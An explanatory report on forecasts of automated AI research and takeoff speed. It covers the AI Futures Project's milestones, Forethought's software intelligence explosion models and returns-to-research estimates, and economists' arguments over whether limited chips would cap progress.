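# When AI research will be automated, how fast progress would then be, and how far chip supply could delay it

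## What the forecasts are about

AI research is the work that makes AI systems more capable. Researchers propose a change to how a model learns, engineers write the code and test it on a cluster of chips, and someone decides from the results what deserves a larger test. Until recently, people did all of this. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now give a large and growing part of it to their own AI systems. A small forecasting literature covers when AI systems will be able to do the whole job and how fast AI would improve once they did.

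Forecasters call the question of when AI research will be automated "timelines" and the question of how fast progress would then be "takeoff". For a long time they worked on the two separately. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 by comparing computers with the brain. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a more elaborate version of the same comparison and got a median of 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, meanwhile, argued in qualitative terms over whether takeoff would be fast or slow.

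The *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates both when AI research will be automated and how fast progress would then be. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In some simulations, AI goes from automating research to far surpassing the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks within months. In others, the acceleration dies out and further gains require more chips. Simulations in which research is automated early also tend to show faster progress afterwards, partly because the same assumptions strengthen the effect of automation before and after that milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, was not sure that this link is real, because if the milestone comes late, companies will have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then, which could make progress extremely fast. A forecast of when AI research will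 be automated therefore doesn't by itself imply how fast progress would be afterwards.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates five questions about speed in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025): how long the handover from human to AI researchers takes, how much faster progress is just after the handover than just before, whether it then keeps accelerating, how fast it eventually becomes, and how far it can go before it meets physical limits. The handover has no sharp start or end. Forethought dates its start from the point where 1% more AI workers adds a tenth as much to the pace of progress as 1% more human researchers, and admits that this cut-off is arbitrary. Over the whole handover, the pace might double, or it might rise a hundredfold. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* starts from the observation that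 automation would make software progress faster even if the feedback from that progress were too weak to keep it accelerating.

### The milestones

A forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which event it refers to. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of every occupation. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines. They range from an AI system having some particular ability to everyone being dead, and include humans being functionally out of the loop in AI research.

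The AI Futures Project avoids some of this confusion by tying its milestones to choices a company could face. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) milestone as reached when the leading company, if forced to choose, would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasting model uses a more exact definition, under which an AC deployed in a company today would, on its own, get as much coding done as the human coders would without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. The milestone covers only coding, not deciding which code is worth writing.

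That second skill is called research taste, and it means setting directions, choosing experiments, and learning the right lesson from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Under the 2025 version of the model, the system must use 1% of the company's computing power and match the taste of a research staff in which everyone is as good as the top person. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so it cannot arrive before an AC does.

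The definition of SAR has changed. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a SAR had to do the best researcher's job faster than a human and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The AI Futures Project later described this requirement as matching what a company's best researchers could do if they were 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The newer definition is easier to meet because a SAR only has to match those researchers without the 30-fold increases. SAR dates forecast in early 2025 and late 2026 therefore refer to different systems.

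Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do all the research and engineering that improves AI without human researchers. The nearest published milestone is SAR, which the AI Futures Project describes as making human researchers obsolete. SAR can fall short of full automation because a company might prefer AI researchers alone to humans alone and still have a few tasks where a person helps. The gap is probably small, and SAR forecasts are the best available evidence on the date of full automation. AC forecasts are a poorer guide because the time from AC to SAR depends on how good the AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments reduces the benefit of faster coding.

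Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) comes after SAR. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate white-collar work in general. Mowshowitz expects it to follow SAR quickly, since a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. That is a claim about takeoff, so people who agree on the date of SAR can still reject it.

To make the forecasts comparable, this report sorts them into three scenarios of its own, based on the date they give for full automation. Full automation comes by the end of 2028 in the fast scenario, in 2029 to 2031 in the middle scenario, and in 2032 or later in the slow scenario. "Fast" and "slow" refer only to that date, so a forecast of full automation in 2034 belongs to the slow scenario even if progress is explosive in the year after.

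The AI Futures Project now also assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters adopted this assumption in August 2026. Before then, they had not settled whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed development. Their current expectation of SAR in 2027, which lies in the fast band, therefore leaves out any deliberate slowdown by governments or companies.

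### Effective compute

A company can get a better model by spending more computing power on training, or by using that power better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Software progress means reaching the same level of ability with fewer of them, through better algorithms or better data. Effective compute multiplies the two. If a company uses 4 times more training compute than before, and its algorithms are 3 times better in the sense that they need a third of the operations, it has

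4 × 3 = 12

times more effective compute. Its new model should be about as capable as one that it would have got from the old algorithms with 12 times the operations. Because such factors multiply, forecasters like to count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and 12 is slightly more than one OOM.

The software half can be seen in gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It took the same amount of training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, calculates from this comparison that efficiency improved 2 to 5 times a year. An earlier, widely used estimate was 3 times a year. The essay's best guess is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.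 Using 10 instead of 3 in the multiplication above gives 40. Projections of effective compute several years ahead therefore compound a yearly rate that nobody knows to within a factor of five.

The multiplication also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but there is some evidence that it does not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed by Epoch AI, compared the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If many innovations behave like this, part of what forecasters record as better algorithms is the effect of larger training runs. However, none of the experiments used more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so applying the result to leading models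 means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

A more basic difficulty is how to measure "the same level of ability". The AI Futures Project now shows its projections by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and says that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Effective compute is still the field's common measure because it lets forecasters combine gains from chips and ideas in one number.

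### What a company does with its chips

An AI company divides its computing power among three uses. Final training runs produce the models that the company releases. Experiments test ideas before the company commits a final run to them. The rest goes to inference, which means running the finished models for customers.

Final training runs seem to take less than half of AI companies' research budgets. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI in 2024 spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, a cost it spread over several years. The training figure covers more than final runs. When Epoch AI priced the final runs of the models OpenAI had released, they accounted for only a small part of the money, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that most of the company's computing power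 that year went to experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports the same pattern for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. This evidence covers only three companies. For Anthropic, Epoch AI derives a coarser split for 2025 from press reports of the company's projections, with about $4.1 billion for research and training together and $2.7 billion for serving users.

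Experiments take so much computing power because small-scale results don't reliably predict large-scale ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many software innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Other innovations work only at large scale. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, or training a model to reason at length before it replies, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but both became important once models had grown. Even if researchers had thought of these methods earlier, they could not have found out that they worked until they had larger models.

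Automation adds another use for computing power, running the AI systems that do the research, though this may take only a modest share. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a hypothetical leading company in 2027 that uses 5 to 10% of its computing power to run these systems, 35% for their experiments and another 20% to generate synthetic training data.

### Three feedback loops

AI can improve AI through software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought treats these as separate feedback loops, each slower to start than the one before. In the software loop, AI systems devise better training methods, better data and better ways of using a finished model. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, while lighter adjustments to an existing model take much less time. All the work happens on computers, and the experts whose knowledge the AI needs already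 work at the AI company. Estimates of the initial increase in the pace of progress range from 2 to 20 times, though Forethought calls them very speculative.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. This too is desk work, but it is more varied, and much less of it is on the internet for an AI to learn from. Factories then have to adopt the finished design and print a stock of new chips, which takes many months. Experts interviewed about an AI that designs chips at 100 times human speed thought it might raise computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year, which would be two to four times the usual pace.

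Chip production is slowest. AI systems and robots would build the chips and the factories, and a new factory takes years. The tasks are physical, so even gathering the data to automate them is slow. There is also less room for a sudden jump, because the number of chips used for training may already be growing very fast by then as companies move chips over from other uses, which they can do only until every chip is used for training.

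Forethought offers this as a rough note. The order of the loops seems well supported, since it depends on delays that anyone can check. The intervals between them are much less certain, because if the software loop quickly produces very capable AI, that AI could start the two hardware loops abruptly and shorten their delays.

For some months at least, and perhaps for years, automated researchers would have to work with roughly the chips that already exist or are on order, and the central dispute is about how much that would hold them back. The researchers would be easy to copy. Forethought imagines the equivalent of millions of researchers replacing a few hundred people who work on software at a leading company, and the policy writer Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, expects effective workforces to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Better software also lets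 the same hardware run more copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. But the chips needed to test the researchers' ideas cannot be copied, so if a thousand times more researchers shared the same cluster, each one's share would be a thousandth as large. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from each, or would move to lines of research that need few chips. Sceptics answer that if an idea that works at small scale can still fail at large scale, it has to be tested at large scale, however clever the researcher who proposed it.

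## Models of AI improving its own software

Economists have long modelled technologies that become harder to improve as they advance, and several forecasters have applied the same equations to AI. They assume that AI systems do all software research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Better software would let a company run more automated researchers on those chips, and they would improve the software further. But they would find the easiest improvements first, so each new one would take more work. Progress would accelerate if the number of researchers grew faster than the amount of work needed for each improvement.

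Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps rising by only half each time, every doubling takes less time than the last. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion, meaning that AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software,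 with no additional chips.

### The condition for acceleration

In the general case, let R be all the research done so far and S the efficiency of the software, both in suitable units. A power law links them:

S = R<sup>r</sup>

The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. To double S, researchers must raise R by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. At r = 1 they have to do as much research again as everyone has done so far, while at r = 2 they need only 41% more. The next doubling then starts from a total that is 2<sup>1/r</sup> times larger, so it takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new research. But the number of automated researchers is proportional to S, so there are now twice as many of them to do it. The time that a doubling takes, relative to the one before, is therefore

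2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

This is less than 1 only if r is greater than 1. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | Time to infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | never |
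| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years | never |

At r = 2, the doublings take 3 months, 2.1 months, 1.5 months and so on. These times form a geometric series that sums to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 10 months. Under the formula, infinitely many more doublings would occur in the roughly ten days after the tenth.

That cannot happen, because any fixed set of chips has some best possible software. Even the best program could not make a pocket calculator perform like a leading expert, for example. As researchers approach that limit, r must fall towards zero. Signals also take time to cross a chip, which limits how quickly anything running on it can change. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare the process with the growth of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 to 400 million but only 40 to double from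 3.2 to 6.4 billion. They regard such acceleration as the steep part of an S-curve that eventually flattens.

If r is below 1, progress slows from the start but can still be fast. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If full automation had cut the first doubling to one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson point out that this would improve software about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together.

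### Estimating r

Human researchers already improve AI software, so forecasters can estimate r before AI research is automated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research. If efficiency doubles every nine months and cumulative research doubles every 18 months, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's work on image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI approximated the research input by counting people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data a system needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve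 a standard class of logic problem. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

These estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they don't fully count new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could plausibly double r, which raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more computing power every year and automated researchers in this scenario would not. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60%, assuming the chips stay fixed and people don't intervene.

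So the range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and the data behind it are weak. A count of authors does not show whether the average researcher became better or worse over the decade. The image-recognition figures measure the computation needed to train a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the computation needed to run one. The most serious problem is that hardware and research effort grew together, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better experiments on bigger computers.

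*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The review's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so it is not an independent check on their method. It too describes the data as limited.

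Progress could also start to sustain its own acceleration before AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that covers partial automation. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by more than 1%. This total includes a direct effect, since existing discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and an effect through AI systems, which become more capable and do more of the research.

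In the basic model of full automation, the direct effect is 1 − 1/r and the effect through AI researchers is 1. They add up to about 1.17 at r = 1.2 and about 0.57 at r = 0.7, so the condition is again that r must exceed 1. The effect through AI is weaker while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From the productivity gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use, and they see evidence that it is rising. This calculation, which they present as back-of-the-envelope, suggests that the feedback was too weak in September 2026 to sustain acceleration by itself, but that this could change before full automation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*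 (2026) likewise places the threshold at the point where gains in research productivity outweigh the rising difficulty of research, which need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence.

### From r to a forecast

Forecasting how much progress would fit into a year requires more than r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add three quantities: how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of full automation, how much a larger workforce helps when everyone works at once, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. By that measure, they estimate that software has recently doubled about every three months.

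Their estimate of r starts from the same image-recognition figure of 1.4 and goes through five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | reduced by judgement | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
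| Returns worsen in the years before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is large compared with the gap between the result and 1. The first is based on small machine-learning experiments, which point to a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which point to about 2.5. Without the first adjustment, the calculation gives less than 0.9 even before the final deduction, which would mean that progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden also make an estimate that counts only the cost of running models, not new abilities. It is between 1 and 2, but it doesn't include the deductions for fixed hardware. In their main model they let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, and they think there is about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

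To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. When five AI researchers estimated the effect directly, their answers implied software progress about 10 times faster. Separate questions about individual sources of speed-up gave 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15, because Davidson and Houlden assume that thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8. They settle on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

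Extra researchers help less than extra speed because they duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden express the overall effect with a parameter p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the parallel workforce doubles. The basic model takes p to be 1. Their median is 0.3, so twice as many researchers make progress only about 23% faster. Each doubling now takes

2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

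times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, the ratio is 0.97 instead of the 0.89 in the basic model. A lower p makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual, without changing the rule that progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The formula also lets additional labour always make up for some of the missing experiment compute, which is the assumption that sceptics dispute most.

Finally, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software, which Davidson and Houlden estimate are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. With all four parameters at their medians, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Later doublings shorten to just under 10 days, then lengthen once r drops below 1. The formula gives 26 doublings in the first year, fewer than the 32 that a constant pace of eight times the recent one would give. In the median case, most of the progress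 therefore comes from the initial speed-up, and a starting r slightly above 1 mainly delays the slowdown.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. The 26 doublings equal six and a half years of software progress at the recent pace, and so a little over three years of overall AI progress. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. To cover their uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. At least three years of overall progress fitted into one year in about 60% of the runs and into four months in about 40%. At least ten years fitted into one year in about 20% of the runs and into four months in about 10%.

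By a rough calculation, the model gives about a 20% probability of an explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI gradually speeds up research for five years before fully automating it. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%, but they also gave that version a higher starting r and more room for improvement.

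Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take no more than one significant figure seriously. The percentages summarise what two informed people believe about four uncertain numbers, and can't make up for the lack of data on r or on the limits of software. Some of the assumptions probably make the forecast too low, above all that companies add no chips after full automation. Others raise it, including the assumptions that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe and that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years.

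### How much room there is

To estimate how far software could improve, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They assume the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which comes to about 10<sup>24</sup> operations over 30 years (about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds). If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, its training is about four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

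People are not perfectly efficient learners either. By the rules that companies use to balance a language model's size against its training data, the brain gets far too little data for its number of connections, and correcting this might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Experts also spend only part of their lives studying their subject, and better teaching material could help. Signals cross the brain slowly, and each connection changes only in response to nearby activity, but AI training can avoid both constraints. Multiplying the possible gains gives an efficiency 4 to 14 orders of magnitude above human learning, though Davidson and Houlden lower the top of that range to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

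No one has observed gains close to this size. The largest improvement in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is a factor of 100 in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. They call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty", and several of the factors are little more than guesses.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) extends the estimate to hardware. For software, it starts from a somewhat larger training run and arrives at about 12 orders of magnitude. For hardware, it compares today's chips with Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. Today's chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. At about ten erasures per operation, the limit permits 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, more than six orders of magnitude more. Only about two of those orders of magnitude seem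 reachable with the present kind of chip. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed the limit.

The estimate for chip production is based on energy. AI chips use between 0.1 and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Their share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow roughly 300,000 times as many chips of the same efficiency, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

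| Feedback loop | Room for growth in effective compute | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 orders of magnitude | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 6 | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 5 on Earth, 14 with all solar energy | about 80% |

The probabilities in the last column come from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who set aside regulation and other human obstacles. Software has the most room for progress unless chip production can use solar energy from space, but the hardware loops are more likely to accelerate because they have higher returns. For chip technology, the three researchers think r is probably comfortably above 1, even allowing for the limits of the present kind of chip. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in robot design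 raises it above 1.

The returns add up when several loops run together. An r of 0.8 in software would not sustain acceleration alone, but together with 0.5 from chip technology it would. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. They therefore consider it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion could slow after about three orders of magnitude, then accelerate again later as AI improves the production of chips. They also think the theoretical ceiling on speed is very high, and find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double about once a day, 100 times faster than in recent years.

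### The time it takes to train new models

In the basic model, every discovery is immediately useful, but a company often has to train a new model to benefit from a better algorithm. If automated researchers had to wait the usual three months for each new generation, software could not double every few days, no matter how many researchers there were.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a company can use some of its software gains to shorten training. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. The company then needs a sixth doubling to halve training time as well. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace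 takes about 20% longer.

The figure of five already belongs to a fairly fast scenario, with an r of about 2.5 in Davidson and Houlden's model. At their median r of 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace doubled, so the one extra doubling that retraining requires would make little difference. Retraining matters most in the most extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, the results barely changed.

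A second calculation by Forethought gives less support to the view that an explosion would happen within months. It assumes that AI research is suddenly fully automated when software progress is already about ten times faster than today but a training run still takes 100 days. The company then divides its training compute equally between finding better algorithms and continually retraining its model. Software typically takes 16 months to reach the mathematical infinity, compared with five months if every discovery takes effect at once. With 30-day training runs, it takes about twice as long as it would if discoveries took effect at once. Unless the other parameters are extreme, the explosion takes more than ten months with 100-day runs and more than seven with 30-day runs.

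The two calculations differ because they make different assumptions about what happens before full automation. If AI takes over research gradually, companies have a reason to shorten their training runs as it does, so the 20% estimate is the better guide. If automation came suddenly, companies would still be using training runs planned for slower progress.

The reply also depends on software improving fast enough for r to stay above 1 after the company uses part of every gain to shorten training. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight. But halving the computation in a run halves the training time only if the company can still spread the work across its chips. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

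Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a finished model with better instructions, better tools or further training on particular skills. These methods have produced large gains, but the returns may diminish if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much the time needed for training would hold back automated research, and they consider it unclear how much these workarounds could help.

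## Can more researchers make up for limited computing power?

Even automated researchers would have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Good researchers waste less chip time on bad ideas, but once they have cut out that waste, the number of experiments the chips can run limits how fast they learn. Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion might answer that progress could still continue very fast. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives the sceptic's reply that each new idea takes more experiments to find as the easy ones run out, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow down.

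People inside AI companies complain of a shortage of chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times more computing power. If chips were the only limit, we would expect a tenfold speedup, so the guess leaves some role for people. The article also points out that automated researchers would compete with experiments for the same chips. It argues that an AI researcher with ideas no better than those of the best human would not be worth running. OpenAI, at least, seems to have found it worthwhile to use chips to run AI for coding. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

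### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let K be experiment compute, L research labour and Y the pace of software progress, with all three set to 1 at today's level. Then

Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly today's progress depends on compute. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. Many economists report the elasticity of substitution instead, which is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the two inputs are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function:

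Y = K<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1 − α</sup>

If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, the speed of progress grows with the square root of labour, so a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times faster. Each further speed-up requires more labour than the last, but with enough labour, progress can reach any speed.

Below zero, there is a ceiling. With K fixed at 1 and α at one half, the formula becomes [½ + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>. Because ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves

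(½)<sup>1/ρ</sup> = 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>

At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32 times today's pace. At ρ = −0.4, it is about 6 times. Without more chips, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could not go faster. The table shows how quickly the pace approaches the limit.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
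| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first four rows are almost the same with ten times the labour, but differ enormously with 100,000 times. A company that had only increased its staff tenfold would therefore have trouble working out which row described it.

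### Evidence from factories

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion in a blog post quoted in Davidson's note for Forethought. It knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked to other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that with a value like this, an explosion would end before software became even ten times more efficient. Davidson could not tell exactly where that figure came from, but his own reconstruction gives the ceiling of about six in the table. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ in general range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100.

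Davidson has many replies. One is that economists made these estimates where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem, because the rows of the table barely differ even at a factor of ten. But such data can neither establish a ceiling nor rule one out, so the reply is a reason to distrust −0.4, not a reason to prefer a higher number.

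He also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix. AI systems that think very fast might reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems right for the parts that involve thinking and writing code, but finding out which research methods still give reliable answers with few chips requires experiments and could take longer.

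Manufacturing data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. That speedup is slightly above the ceiling at ρ = −0.4, so anyone who believes the survey has to reject Epoch AI's number, at least with equal weights. But the survey is only eight people's guesses. Smarter researchers would raise the ceiling only if they learned more from each unit of compute, not if the formula counts them simply as more labour.

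More researchers might make up for limited computing power by reducing how much of it each experiment needs. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. The number of experiments then grows with the number of researchers, rather than staying fixed as the sceptic assumes. The sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. If each of these uses, say, 1% of the company's computing power, the company can only ever run a hundred at a time. Davidson replies that researchers might be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. He adds that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

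The historical part of this reply is weaker than it looks. The relevant number may be how many such experiments one leading company can run, and that number stays the same if the company spends ten times as much on both its final run and its experiments. The number of researchers also grew throughout the decade, which could have hidden some of the effect.

Davidson puts more weight on a direct judgement about the ceiling. With unlimited research labour, a company could design much better experiments, stop the failing ones early, test ideas at smaller scale and optimise all of its code. A washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Finally, he argues that a company has several ways to improve AI,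 including better tools around a finished model and data that the model generates, and needs only one of them to avoid the bottleneck. This is a fair criticism of a formula in which the scarcer input always dominates, but it still requires one of those methods to produce a lot of progress by itself.

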